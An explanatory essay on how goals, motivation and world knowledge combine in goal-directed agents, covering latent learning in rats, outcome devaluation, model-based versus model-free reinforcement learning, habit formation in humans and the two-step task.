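# How reasoning and motivation interact in goal-directed agents, natural and artificial

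## What goals, motivation and world knowledge are

A goal-directed agent is a person, an animal or a machine that acts to bring something about, and to do so it has to combine what it wants with what it knows. Take someone training for the Boston marathon. She follows a running plan, eats sensibly and would rather not get hurt. Then she learns that regular stretching helps to prevent injuries, and she adds it to her practice. She wants exactly what she wanted the week before. Her knowledge has changed, and her behaviour has followed. (Whether stretching really does prevent injuries is beside the point. It is enough that she believes it.)

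Abel and Ho (2026) use this example in *The syntax and semantics of goals* to work out what a goal is. A goal is a representation of something to bring about or maintain, and it steers behaviour towards whatever makes that outcome more likely. Abel and Ho give goals two properties. One is that they control behaviour rationally. The goal of running the marathon directs the runner towards actions likely to help her finish and away from actions that are not. A desire need not do this, since she may long to play the cello for years and never pick one up. A habit need not do it either, because a situation triggers the habit whether or not the agent still wants the outcome.

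The other property is that goals combine with one another and with knowledge. Combining "run the marathon" with "avoid injury" produces a new goal, running the marathon without getting injured. She still goes out for practice runs, but she lengthens them only gradually. In the stretching case, a goal combines with knowledge, which Abel and Ho think is perhaps the hallmark of goal-directed behaviour. They offer the two properties as what motivates most formal accounts of goals, not as necessary and sufficient conditions, so the properties can't settle whether a doubtful case, such as a thermostat, has goals. Some psychologists also require commitment. *Hierarchical Brain Networks Active in Approach and Avoidance Goal Pursuit* (Spielberg, Heller and Miller, 2013) adopts a definition that includes a commitment to pursue the goal, sustained over time.

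The runner's knowledge of training and injuries is part of her world model, an agent's internal knowledge of what follows from what, including the results of its own actions. She is planning when she uses this model to work out where a course of action would lead before she takes it. Her wants also vary with her motivational state, a temporary condition, such as hunger or curiosity, that changes how much an agent values outcomes. A drive is a motivational state that is tied to a need and grows as the need goes unmet. Thirst on a long run is a drive, but curiosity about a new route probably isn't one in this sense, because it isn't tied to any obvious need.

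### Reward, value and the Markov decision process

Psychologists and computer scientists now often describe all this in one mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013) lists its four components: states, the situations an agent can be in; the actions available in each state; transitions between states, which actions bring about, often only with some probability; and utilities, the immediate worth of each state. Most of the literature calls utilities rewards. A reward is a number given for an experience, which an agent learns from or someone uses to score its behaviour. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. The agent's task is to find a good policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation. Some goals may not fit into such numbers, which is one reason researchers have devised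 other formal languages for goals.

Knowledge and wanting sit in different places here. A world model is a model of the transitions. Motivational states act on the rewards: water, as Dolan and Dayan note, is more valuable to a thirsty subject. The two meet in value, the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation or action onwards, with later reward usually counted for less. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026), in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, write the value of taking action *a* in state *s* as

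$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s,\;a_0=a\right]$$

Here *R*(*s*ₜ) is the reward in the state the agent occupies *t* steps from now. The discount factor γ, normally between 0 and 1, reduces rewards more the further off they are. 𝔼 is the average over everything that might happen, weighted by probability, if the agent follows policy π after its first action.

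To apply the formula to the runner, suppose that finishing the marathon has a reward of 10 and is three steps away. With γ at 0.9, a certain finish is worth 10 × 0.9³ today, or 7.29. Stretching is dull and has a reward of −0.5 at the next step, which is worth −0.45 today. At first she thinks she has a 60% chance of finishing whether she stretches or not. Skipping the stretches then has a value of 4.37 and doing them 3.92, so she skips them. Once she believes that stretching raises her chance to 80%, its value rises to 5.38 and she stretches, even though the rewards have not changed.

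If she keeps the new belief but loses interest in the race, so that finishing is worth 1 instead of 10, the value of stretching falls to 0.13 and the value of skipping to 0.44. She skips again. Someone watching her could not tell whether she did not know about stretching or did not care about finishing. Experimental psychologists argued over a version of this ambiguity in rats for much of the 1930s and 1940s.

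### Hull, Tolman and latent learning

Clark Hull, at Yale, wanted a psychology that could stand beside the physical sciences. In *Behavior Postulates and Corollaries* (1949), he set out to find quantitative first principles from which a theorist could deduce the behaviour of mammals. As *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map* recounts, he rejected all appeal to introspection, explained learning with a few intermediate quantities (habit strength, drive, incentive) that he tied to observable events, and hoped to calculate the probability of every response on every trial. Habit strength was the bond between a stimulus and a response, and it grew when the response was followed by reinforcement, which Hull understood as relief from a drive. For example, when a hungry animal eats, its hunger eases, and it becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did just before. Hull calculated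 the strength of a response by multiplying habit strength by drive and incentive. So even in Hull's theory, a rat could learn a response and not perform it for lack of drive, although it could not learn the response without reinforcement.

Edward Tolman thought this left out the animal's knowledge. *Place vs. Response Learning* reprints a student's recollection of Tolman telling a lecture audience that an O for "organism" had to go between the S for stimulus and the R for response. Tolman held that a rat in a maze builds something like a map, which then guides it.

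*Tell me why*, a paper on episodic memory, describes a well-known experiment that Tolman and Honzik ran in 1930. Three groups of hungry rats ran a maze. The first found food at the end from the first day and got steadily faster. The second never found any and improved little. The third found none until the eleventh day, when the experimenters put food in. These rats then caught up with the first group and even outran it. They had apparently been learning the maze all along, with no reason to show it, which psychologists call latent learning. According to Ormrod's (2008) summary, Tolman concluded that reinforcement influences performance rather than learning.

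Hull's theory could still explain this result. The second group did improve a little, which *Tell me why* attributes to the small reward of getting out of the maze. If leaving the maze is reinforcing, the third group was reinforced all along, and the food could simply have raised the incentive, which in Hull's theory multiplies the habit strength the rats already had.

A later kind of experiment, which Dolan and Dayan also count as latent learning, is harder to explain away. Experimenters trained two groups of thirsty rats to press a lever, one group for water and the other for a salt solution. When both groups were later deprived of salt, the rats trained with the salt solution pressed more, although the lever no longer delivered anything. They had learned that the liquid contained salt before they needed any. A general drive that multiplied old habits would presumably have raised pressing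 equally in both groups.

Tolman's larger claim about maps has fared worse. In his 1946 "sunburst" maze, he and his colleagues blocked the roundabout route that rats had learned and offered them a fan of new paths. Of 53 rats, 19 chose the path that led straight towards the food's old location. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 such experiments from 13 published studies, including the original, and found shortcut-taking above chance in only 17% of them. This weakens the case for shortcuts as proof of a map, but doesn't affect the evidence for latent learning. Tolman was also less of a rebel than he is usually made out to be. *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* (Delmore, 2025) argues that people who see his famous 1948 article as a farewell to behaviourism are reading later psychology back into it.

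### Simon on motives and attention

By the 1960s the arguments had moved to computer programs that simulated human problem solving. The psychologist Ulric Neisser complained in 1963 that such programs obviously lacked two features of human thinking, which starts out bound up with feelings and nearly always serves several motives at once. Herbert Simon, who had helped to write some of the programs, accepted this as a fair description and tried to address it. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), he began by arguing that the nervous system does only a few things at a time, so an organism with many needs has to divide this limited capacity among them.

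An agent that pursues one goal at a time needs a way of ending goals, or the first would occupy it forever. A goal may end because the agent has achieved it, has achieved it well enough, has run out of time, or has tried every method it had. Other goals wait in a queue. Simon argued that a queue is good enough only if the agent's needs together take up a small part of the time available and each need raises its goal early enough. Hunger, for example, has to begin long enough before starvation to allow for the search for food.

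Some events and needs require an immediate response, so the organism also needs a way to interrupt what it is doing. Some process has to monitor for them during the main activity, and interrupt it for a loud noise, an alarming memory or a drive that has grown past its threshold. Simon tied much of what people call emotion to this mechanism.

Simon used "motivation" to mean whatever controls attention at a given time, rather than a separate force. This gave him a qualified version of Tolman's answer on latent learning. Motives determine which goal is active, the goal determines what the animal attends to, and the animal learns about what it attends to, without reward, as long as it can see the results. Latent learning should then occur mainly when no other strong drive is competing, which a review of the experiments had already found. Agreement with known results is weak support, but Simon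 also made a prediction that could fail. A hungry rat can learn where in a maze it will get a shock, even though the shock has nothing to do with food. Simon predicted that the hungrier the rat is, the less it will learn of this kind.

### Reinforcement learning takes over the dispute

The early maze experimenters had no exact way to describe how hard their tasks were or what a rat with a map ought to do. Reinforcement learning, the study of how a system can learn to choose the actions that bring the most reward, later gave both psychology and computer science a way to do this. Under model-based control, an agent chooses an action by using a world model to predict its consequences, much as Tolman's rat would. Under model-free control, it relies on a stored value learned from past reward, without predicting consequences, which is closer to Hull's account. Menezes and colleagues write that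 model-free methods need a lot of data and must relearn when the environment changes, while model-based methods take more computation and accumulate errors where the model is wrong.

The simulated agent built by Menezes and colleagues takes a middle approach. For each place and action, it stores how often it can expect to visit every other place afterwards (the "successor representation" of their title). It separately stores how rewarding each place is, and multiplies the two to get a value. Menezes and colleagues let such agents explore a simulated maze for 50 trials without reward, then put a reward at the goal. Averaged over 30 simulations, these agents reached the goal faster from then on than agents that started with the reward in place and no prior exploration. The results match those from real rats in direction but not in exact numbers.

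However, agents gained most from unrewarded trials that ended where the reward would later appear, and an older experiment had found the same in rats. The agents' stored knowledge of the maze contained no reward, but it depended on where they had been going, which for an animal depends a good deal on what it wants.

### One system or two

Researchers disagree on whether motivation and cognition are two interacting systems or two descriptions of one system. According to Spielberg and colleagues, much work on goal pursuit treats them as separable processes, in which cognition acquires and represents knowledge while motivation selects goals and starts and sustains action. Many theorists respond that the two at least overlap and depend on each other, and some argue that they are facets of a single construct. Spielberg and colleagues find insufficient grounds for assuming that the two are separate,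 and they acknowledge that some of what they classify as motivation could just as validly be called cognition.

The salt-deprived rats are good evidence that motivation and knowledge are separate, because their behaviour shifted when their need changed but their knowledge did not. The runner who hears about stretching is the reverse case, in which behaviour shifts because knowledge changes while the goal stays the same.

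How easily motivation can be separated from knowledge depends on what is meant by motivation, and fields differ on this. Braver, Krug and colleagues (2014), in *Mechanisms of motivation–cognition interaction*, compare the usage of several fields. Researchers on animal learning began with drives much like Hull's, in which a departure from a bodily set-point triggers behaviour to correct it. They then found that changing the size or quality of an outcome affects behaviour much as hunger or thirst does, which suggested that bodily states work by changing what the animal expects the outcome to be worth. Social psychologists divide motivation into desirability and feasibility, and feasibility is an expectation of success, which is a belief in the ordinary sense. Cognitive neuroscientists often multiply the money on offer by the chance of getting it and use the product as a proxy for motivation.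 These last two usages include knowledge in motivation, which makes the two hard to separate.

The Markov decision process removes some of the confusion by separating transitions from rewards, and both from value, which combines them. People have used "motivation" for both reward and value. But describing transitions and rewards separately does not show that a brain stores them separately. A purely model-free agent stores only value, without the transitions and rewards needed to recalculate it. Dolan and Dayan report that behaviour tends to start out goal-directed and become habitual with long training, so whether even a single rat keeps the two separate may depend on how long it has trained. Early in training, an experimenter can change what the rat wants without changing what it knows. Outcome devaluation does this by making the food worthless, and the rat then presses the lever less, whereas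 after enough training it keeps pressing.

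## How knowledge and current desire combine to select an action

Outcome devaluation tests whether an action is goal-directed, under a definition that the Cambridge psychologist Anthony Dickinson developed with several colleagues. On this definition, an action is goal-directed if it depends on knowing that it causes an outcome and on wanting that outcome now. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, describe this as an interaction between a belief and a desire. For example, a rat's lever press is goal-directed if the rat presses because it expects sugar and wants it, but not if it presses just because the lever is in front of it, no matter how much sugar pressing has earned it in the past.

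The two rats behave alike as long as nothing changes. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change either the desire or the belief, leave the other alone, and see whether the pressing changes.

### Changing the desire

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) changed rats' desire for a food after training them to press a lever. The hungry rats had learned to press for one of two foods, sugar pellets or grain pellets, and had received the other regardless of what they did. The experimenters then removed the lever and gave the rats an aversion to one food by making them ill after they ate it. For the experimental group this was the food they had pressed for, and for the control group it was the free food. When the lever was returned, the experimental group pressed less than the control group.

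The control group had been ill too, so feeling unwell or being put off food in general can't explain the difference. Later tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The rats had no lever during the illness, so they could not have come to associate pressing with nausea. The final test was "in extinction", meaning pressing delivered nothing, so the rats could not learn during the test that the lever led to food they now disliked. They had to combine what they had learned about the lever in one phase with the dislike of the food they had acquired in another.

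A rat may not find out that it dislikes a food until it tastes the food again. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews experiments in which rats that had been ill once pressed less only if they had tasted the food again before the test, a process known as incentive learning. So a rat that keeps pressing may have an accurate belief about what pressing produces but an out-of-date desire for the food.

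The test requires no theory of what goes on inside the subject. Experimenters have found the same effect in monkeys and people, and they could in principle run the test on a language model.

### Changing the belief

The other half of the definition is the belief that the action causes the outcome. Experimenters test for this belief with contingency degradation, in which food starts to come whether or not the animal presses. The animal still wants the food, and food still sometimes follows a press, but pressing no longer affects whether food comes.

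Perez and Dickinson describe the first experiment of this kind with freely pressing animals, which Hammond published in 1980. In each second, a rat's first press had a fixed probability of producing a reward. Hammond then added a probability of a free reward at the end of any second in which the rat had not pressed. If both probabilities are 0.05, a rat that presses once a second gets about three rewards a minute, and so does a rat that never presses. When Hammond made the two probabilities equal, the rats did not keep up the pressing they had learned.

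Free food might reduce pressing only because a rat can't press while it is eating. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in 1998 by varying which food came free. Their rats pressed for one food with a probability of 0.05 per press, and then free food began to arrive with the same probability in each second without a press. For some rats the free food was the same as the food they were pressing for, and for others it was different. Both groups had extra food to eat, but the second group could still get more of one particular food by pressing, and they pressed more. People also press less, and judge that their action has less effect, when outcomes become more likely without their doing anything.

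Timing also affects the belief. Perez and Dickinson cite an experiment by Urcelay and Jonkman (2019) in which a 20-second delay between press and food made rats insensitive to devaluation. The rats still pressed for food in the everyday sense, but apparently not because they expected it to follow.

### Two ways of valuing a lever

A numerical example makes the difference between model-based and model-free control easiest to see. Suppose a rat has only two options: press a lever, which always delivers food worth 10 to it, or groom, which is worth 1. Then the food spoils and its value drops to 0.

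A model-based agent separately stores the fact that pressing a lever leads to food and the value of that food. Before the food spoils, it calculates the value of pressing as 1 × 10, or 10. Afterwards, it calculates 1 × 0, or 0, and grooms instead, without having to press the lever again to learn this.

A model-free agent stores only the result, that pressing is worth 10. It changes this number when it presses and sees what reward *r* follows, by the rule

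$$Q_{\text{new}}=Q_{\text{old}}+\alpha\,(r-Q_{\text{old}})$$

The part in brackets is the reward prediction error, the gap between the reward the agent got and the one it expected. The learning rate α sets what fraction of the gap the agent closes each time. When the food is spoiled, the stored value of pressing is still 10, so the agent presses. In an extinction test the agent receives nothing, so *r* is 0, and with α at 0.2 the value falls to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12. It drops below the value of grooming after the eleventh press.

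A model-free agent whose food is still good would also press exactly eleven times, because it gets no food in the extinction test either. This is why the experiments compare a devalued group with a control group. All rats slow down when a lever stops delivering food, but a greater slowdown in the devalued group shows that their pressing is goal-directed, because it depends on whether the food is still worth having.

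Once the lever delivers food again, the two model-free agents start to behave differently, because one keeps getting 10 and the other keeps getting 0. *Stimulus control of habits* reports this pattern in rats. Some had become ill after eating sucrose pellets, and others had received harmless salt injections. In extinction, the two groups pressed about equally. When pressing produced pellets again, the rats with the aversion pressed less. Their aversion therefore affected their pressing only once pellets followed the presses.

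A model-free agent's stored number depends on what the agent wanted when it learned that number. *A generative spiking neural-network model of goal-directed behaviour and one-step planning* (Basanisi, Brovelli and colleagues, 2020) points out that a world model, by contrast, describes how the world responds to actions regardless of the current goal, so an agent that has one can plan for a new goal straight away.

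### The successor representation

The successor representation, which the simulated maze-runners of Menezes and colleagues used, falls between the two. Peter Dayan proposed it in 1993. If *M*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the expected discounted number of visits to state *s*′ after action *a* in state *s*, and *R*(*s*′) is the reward there, then

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_{s'}M(s,a,s')\,R(s')$$

Suppose a press opens a door to a room that leads to food. Without discounting, *M* from pressing to food is 1. If the food spoils, the agent multiplies 1 by the new reward of 0 and stops pressing. It passes the devaluation test without simulating any step of the route.

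Now suppose the food is still worth 10, but an experimenter blocks the way from the room to the food, then places the agent directly in the room so that it learns this. A model-based agent infers that pressing is now worth nothing, because pressing leads to the room and the room no longer leads to food. An agent with a simple successor representation still has its old entry of 1 from pressing to food, so it multiplies this by 10 and presses. It will correct the entry only after making the whole journey again or replaying it in memory.

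Outcome devaluation therefore cannot prove that a rat planned. A rat that passes the test has not relied on a stored value alone, but instead of planning, it may have combined a long-run prediction of where its action leads with an up-to-date reward. Both methods would satisfy Dickinson's definition reasonably well, since in both the rat acts on what the lever leads to and how much it wants that outcome. To tell them apart, an experimenter has to change where the rat's actions lead as well as how much it wants the food.

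### When training produces habits, and when it doesn't

Adams reported in 1982 that rats lose their sensitivity to devaluation with long training. After he devalued the food, rats that had made 100 rewarded lever presses pressed less, but rats that had made 500 pressed as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. Other laboratories have replicated the effect several times, and it is the main reason for thinking that repetition turns actions into habits.

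Brain lesions in rats also support the idea of two systems. Rats with damage to the prelimbic area of the medial prefrontal cortex ignore devaluation even after little training, whereas rats with damage to the neighbouring infralimbic area remain sensitive to it even after a lot. Damage to the inner and outer parts of the dorsal striatum, a region deeper in the brain, produces a similar split. If a single process controlled all lever pressing, it would be hard to explain why damage to one area leaves only habits while damage to the area beside it prevents them.

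Factors other than the amount of training also matter. The earliest attempts to show a devaluation effect with freely pressing rats all failed, and Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the schedule on which the rats earned their food. Those experiments used interval schedules, on which a reward becomes available after some time has passed and the next press collects it. Adams and Dickinson had used a ratio schedule, on which every press has the same chance of producing food.

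Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules directly in 1983. They linked each rat on a ratio schedule to a partner on an interval schedule, so that both had the same probability of reward per press. Devaluing the reward reduced pressing in the ratio group but not in the interval group. The result held when they matched the number of rewards per minute instead. This difference is hard to explain with the usual kind of reinforcement learning, which bases an action's value on the probability of reward.

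Dickinson's explanation is that rats learn what the lever does from the correlation between how fast they press and how fast food arrives. Take a ratio schedule that pays one press in 20. A rat that presses 20 times a minute gets one pellet a minute, and if it doubles its rate it gets two. On an interval schedule the relation is roughly

$$Y=\frac{B}{tB+a}$$

where *Y* is rewards per minute, *B* is presses per minute, *t* is the programmed interval and *a* is a constant that depends on the experiment. With *t* at one minute and *a* at 1, going from 20 presses to 40 raises the pellets from 0.95 a minute to 0.98. The rat would hardly notice, and from its own experience it has little reason to believe that pressing harder gets it more food.

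The same idea could explain why overtraining produces habits. A well-practised rat presses at a steady rate, and a constant rate can't correlate with anything. If so, a schedule that makes the rate vary should keep the rat goal-directed. When food becomes available at fixed intervals, rats slow down after each pellet and speed up as the next one approaches. DeRusso and colleagues found in 2010 that rats remained sensitive to devaluation after extended training at fixed intervals, but not after extended training at random intervals. This finding fits Perez and Dickinson's theory, but it came before their simulations, so it didn't test a prediction made in advance.

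However, many devaluation studies have found no habit even after extensive training, according to the review *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action*. In *Maintained goal-directed control with overtraining on ratio schedules* (Garr, Padovan-Hernandez and colleagues, 2021), rats stayed goal-directed on both random and fixed ratio schedules, and their goal-directed control appeared to get stronger over time. Jonkman and colleagues (2010) found that rats were still sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions on an interval schedule. In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, 44 rats that pressed for alcohol pressed less after free access to alcohol than after free access to sucrose. This was as true after at least 100 sessions as after 50, although some individuals became more habitual and others less.

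Perez and Dickinson reply that the schedule and the amount of training matter only through their effect on the correlation between pressing and reward that the animal experiences over the last few minutes. They may be right, but the theory is then hard to test without a detailed record of each rat's pressing.

Having a choice of actions during training seems to protect against habits. Kosaki and Dickinson (2010) trained rats on interval schedules, giving one group a lever for grain and a lever for sugar solution, and another group a single lever. The two-lever rats remained sensitive to devaluation, even when tested with only one lever present, while the single-lever rats did not. Habits can also be reversed. When experimenters swapped the usual pellet for a different one in a last training session, rats that had apparently formed a habit became sensitive to devaluation again. Presumably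 they had still known what the lever produced, but that knowledge had stopped controlling what they did.

### Which system is in control

An animal with both a model-based and a model-free system needs some way to settle which one controls its behaviour when they disagree. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005), Nathaniel Daw, Yael Niv and Peter Dayan proposed that each system estimates an action's value and how uncertain that estimate is, and that the system with the less uncertain estimate controls the action.

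The two kinds of uncertainty change differently with experience. A world model makes good use of a few observations because each one can inform the value of many actions. But working out values from it takes a lot of computation, and shortcuts and errors add noise at every step that more experience does not remove. A stored value builds up slowly from reward to reward, so it is unreliable at first but becomes precise after long training in a stable environment. Suppose that early in training the model-based system values a press at 9, give or take 2, and the model-free system values it at 5, give or take 4. The model-based system is in control because its estimate is less uncertain, and the rat is sensitive to devaluation. After several hundred presses, the margins might be 1 for the model-based system and 0.5 for the model-free one. The model-free system would then be in control, and spoiling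 the food would not immediately change the rat's behavior.

The model explains more than the effects of overtraining. When a rat has two levers and two foods, it gets less experience with each, so its stored values stay uncertain for longer and it remains goal-directed, as Kosaki and Dickinson later found. An action right next to the food, such as putting a nose into the food tray, requires only a short calculation with little noise, so it should stay sensitive to devaluation after lever pressing has become insensitive. However, the model does not obviously explain why ratio and interval schedules would have different effects when the number of rewards is the same. It also leaves out the effort of calculation, whereas in other models an agent plans only when the expected improvement is worth that effort.

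Perez and Dickinson do not have the systems compete at all. In their model, the two strengths add up:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\tau(Ig+h-C)}}$$

*p* is the probability of a press, *g* is the strength of the goal-directed system and *h* is the strength of the habit. *I* is 1 when the animal wants the outcome and 0 when it does not, and τ and *C* set the steepness and midpoint of the curve. Suppose rats on both schedules have a habit strength of 0.3, and the ratio rats also have a goal-directed strength of 0.4. The totals are 0.7 for the ratio rats and 0.3 for the interval rats. Devaluation removes the 0.4, which leaves both groups at 0.3.

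This is what happened in the 1983 experiment. After devaluation, the ratio rats pressed about as much as the interval rats, which suggests that a habit had been contributing to their pressing all along, together with the goal. If the model-based system had been in sole control, the ratio rats should have nearly stopped, unless control switched back and forth between the systems. However, Perez and Dickinson based the addition rule on this experiment, so the good fit is no surprise. The fit also depends on the assumption that the illness made the food completely worthless.

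An agent can also use uncertainty to judge whether it knows enough to plan. In the simulated network of Basanisi and colleagues, the agent plans when its world model is fairly certain and tries things out when it is not. The network reproduced how people learned and how long they took to respond in a task where they had to find which of five buttons was correct for each of three colours. This shows that an agent can build a world model while using it, but it isn't evidence about how planning gives way to habit.

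### The dispute over human habits

Psychologists have found it surprisingly hard to produce habits in the laboratory, given that most people would say they have them. For years the main evidence that they could was a 2009 study by Tricomi and colleagues. Two groups, of 16 and 15 people, pressed keys for two snacks, one group for one day and the other for three. They then ate one of the snacks until they no longer wanted it. Afterwards, the three-day group cut back less on pressing for that snack.

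de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five attempts to show that longer training produces stronger habits in people. All five failed. In the first, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then disconnected the electrode on one wrist and told the students so. The students cut their responses to the harmless signal by 74%, and to the signal that still threatened a shock by 2%. The extra practice made no significant difference to this.

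The second experiment used loud noises instead of shocks, with 72 people and 4, 48 or 96 trials per signal. People again largely stopped responding when there was nothing left to avoid (responses fell by 79%), and those with the most practice were no less flexible than those with the least. In the third, 43 people learned which key earned which coins, with 32 repetitions for some signals and 160 for others. A "stock market crash" then made some coins worthless, and people had to respond under time pressure, which ought to favour habits. The last two experiments repeated the snack study.

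None of these failures is decisive by itself. In the first two experiments, a Bayesian comparison found that the data fit an effect of training and no effect about equally well. The students with only two practice trials also responded less overall, which may have hidden a difference. Even 160 repetitions are few compared with the number behind a habit like locking the front door. But five failures with four tasks suggest that the snack result was fragile, and other laboratories have had trouble repeating it too.

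The failures also affect how to interpret studies of patients. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder do worse than others on devaluation tests, which psychologists have often taken as a sign of overactive habits. But poor performance only shows that the outcome's value is not controlling the action, which could be due to either strong habits or weak goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues think their results favour weak goal-directed control.

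Newer methods have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* describes a game that people played on their phones in everyday life, and reports that longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation. But the most engaged players were more likely to stay goal-directed, even though they had practised and won more. This is hard to reconcile with any account in which habits grow with rewarded repetition alone.

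*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* presents a task that produces inflexible responses within about an hour and measures habit separately from control, instead of treating one as the absence of the other. The researchers had to exclude about half the participants in one version and about 30% in another. They have not yet shown that the task agrees with other tests of habit or with people's habits outside the laboratory. So it seems likely that experimenters can produce something like a habit in people, but not by repetition alone.

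### The two-step task

Much of the evidence that people use both systems comes from a different kind of experiment, which does not need long training. Daw and colleagues introduced the two-step task in 2011, in *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors*. A participant first chooses between two options, A and B. Option A leads to state X 70% of the time and to state Y 30% of the time, and option B does the reverse. In X or Y, the participant makes a second choice, which may win money. The chances of winning change slowly, so participants win more if they keep learning.

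Trials with a rare transition distinguish model-free from model-based learning. Suppose a participant chooses A, lands in Y through the rare transition, and wins. A model-free learner credits A with the win and tends to choose it again. A model-based learner raises its estimate of Y and switches to B, which leads to Y more often. If Y now seems worth 0.6 and X 0.4, then A is worth 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.46, and B is worth 0.54.

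| Last trial | Model-free agent tends to | Model-based agent tends to |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, win | repeat | repeat |
| Rare transition, win | repeat | switch |
| Common transition, no win | switch | switch |
| Rare transition, no win | switch | repeat |

People were more likely to repeat a first choice after a win, as a model-free agent would be, but the effect of a win also depended on whether the transition had been common or rare, as it would for a model-based agent. Daw and colleagues concluded that people mix the two strategies. Brain scans showed that prediction-error signals in the ventral striatum, which researchers had associated with model-free learning, also reflected model-based values.

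Thomas Akam, Rui Costa and Peter Dayan showed in *Simple plans or sophisticated habits?* (2015) that an agent can produce the model-based pattern without planning if it treats the result of the last trial as part of its present situation. There are four possible results (a win or a loss in X, and a win or a loss in Y) and two options, so the agent needs eight stored values. Ordinary model-free learning will eventually teach it that B is the better choice after a win in Y. It will then switch to B as a planner would, without having learned that B leads to Y. This takes a lot of practice, so it is a bigger worry for animals that have done the task for weeks than for people who do it once.

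Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare raised the opposite problem in *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020). They found that many participants misunderstand the task, whose usual instructions are rather abstract. They also showed by simulation that a purely model-based agent with a wrong model can look like a mixture of the two systems. So they gave people a fuller story that explained every event, in which magic carpets usually fly to one mountain but the wind sometimes blows them to another. People's choices then became almost entirely model-based, with little or no sign of simple model-free learning.

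The model-free half of the 2011 result may therefore come largely from people who were planning but misunderstood the task. People may still have a model-free system, since a clear story could make planning easier and so reduce their reliance on that system. But the possibility of confusion makes the usual score on the task a poor measure of how habitual someone is. In an exploratory analysis, the phone-game study also found that people who relied more on model-free learning were more goal-directed when their outcomes lost value, and that model-based learning was related to neither habits nor goal-directed behaviour. If that result holds up, model-free learning and habit are not the same thing in people, even though both predict that a rat will keep pressing for spoiled food.

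## How bodily needs change the value of an outcome

The devaluation experiments changed a food's value to a rat by making the rat ill, but in ordinary life hunger changes it several times a day. A pellet is worth a lot before a meal and very little after one, so a rat that plans needs an updated value. Its current hunger might determine that value directly, or the rat might have to remember what the pellet was like the last time it ate one in the same state.

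### Learning what hunger does to food

Experiments by Bernard Balleine suggest that, at least for lever pressing, hunger raises the value of a food through the memory of eating it while hungry. *Animal emotion*, a review of how researchers define emotion in animals, describes an early experiment, from 1992. Rats that were not hungry learned to press a lever for one of two unfamiliar foods, high-protein pellets or a carbohydrate solution. Balleine then made some of them hungry and tested them all in extinction, when pressing no longer produced food. The hungry rats pressed no more than the others. But rats that had eaten one of the foods while hungry before the test did press more for that food.

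The same thing happens when hunger falls. Burton and Balleine (2022) report in *The positive valence system, adaptive behaviour and the origins of reward* that rats that learned to press while hungry slow down only after they have eaten the food while full. In another experiment, hungry rats learned one action for pellets and another for sugar solution, and then became thirsty instead. They worked harder for the solution only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. Experimenters have found the same pattern with warmth and sex as rewards. Dickinson and Balleine concluded in 1994 that hunger and thirst do not act directly on goal-directed actions. The animal has to learn what an outcome is worth in a given state by consuming it in that state. This is the same incentive learning that follows illness.

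A rat has to learn that hunger makes food better. An adult rat presumably learned this about its usual food long ago, so the 1992 experiment had to use new foods. Burton and Balleine cite experiments in which hungry rat pups did not look for food unless they had eaten while hungry before. Thirsty pups had to learn about water in the same way.

Another explanation draws on Daw, Niv and Dayan's idea that the less uncertain system is in control. The planning system may work out the new value at once but be unsure of it because the state is unfamiliar. A habit would then stay in control until the rat has tasted the food. Dayan and Berridge (2014), in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning*, treat the matter as open. One difficulty with this explanation is that, according to Burton and Balleine, changes in drive affect habits directly. If a habit had been in control in the 1992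 experiment, hunger should probably have increased the pressing straight away.

### The salt experiment

Animals respond differently to cues, which are signals that predict an outcome whatever the animal does. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, used a metal lever as a cue. The lever slid out of the wall with a sound, and then a tube squirted salt solution three times as salty as seawater into the rat's mouth, whether or not the rat pressed the lever. Another lever signalled sugar solution and a third signalled nothing. After at least 50 pairings of lever and taste, the 12 rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever, but turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

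Robinson and Berridge then injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the body's signals of sodium deficiency, a state these rats had never been in. The next day they presented the levers without any solution. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats approached, sniffed and nibbled it, and they pushed it down more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They did this even though strong salt had always tasted disgusting to them. The rats treated the other two levers as before, so the drugs had not simply made them more active or fonder of levers. When their sodium returned to normal, the salt lever lost much of its attraction, although they had not tasted the solution since the day of the test.

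Only twelve rats were tested, but nearly all of them changed their behavior on the first trial. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that the training with sugar may have helped by making it possible for a metal lever to attract the rats at all.

The result suggests another explanation for the latent learning experiment in which rats short of salt pressed more on a lever that had once delivered salt solution. Those rats had not tasted the solution while they needed salt, so it seems they should not have pressed more if incentive learning was necessary. Robinson and Berridge point out that such a lever is also a cue for salt. The rats knew that the lever went with salt, but they may have pressed it because it attracted them, not because they had worked out how to get salt.

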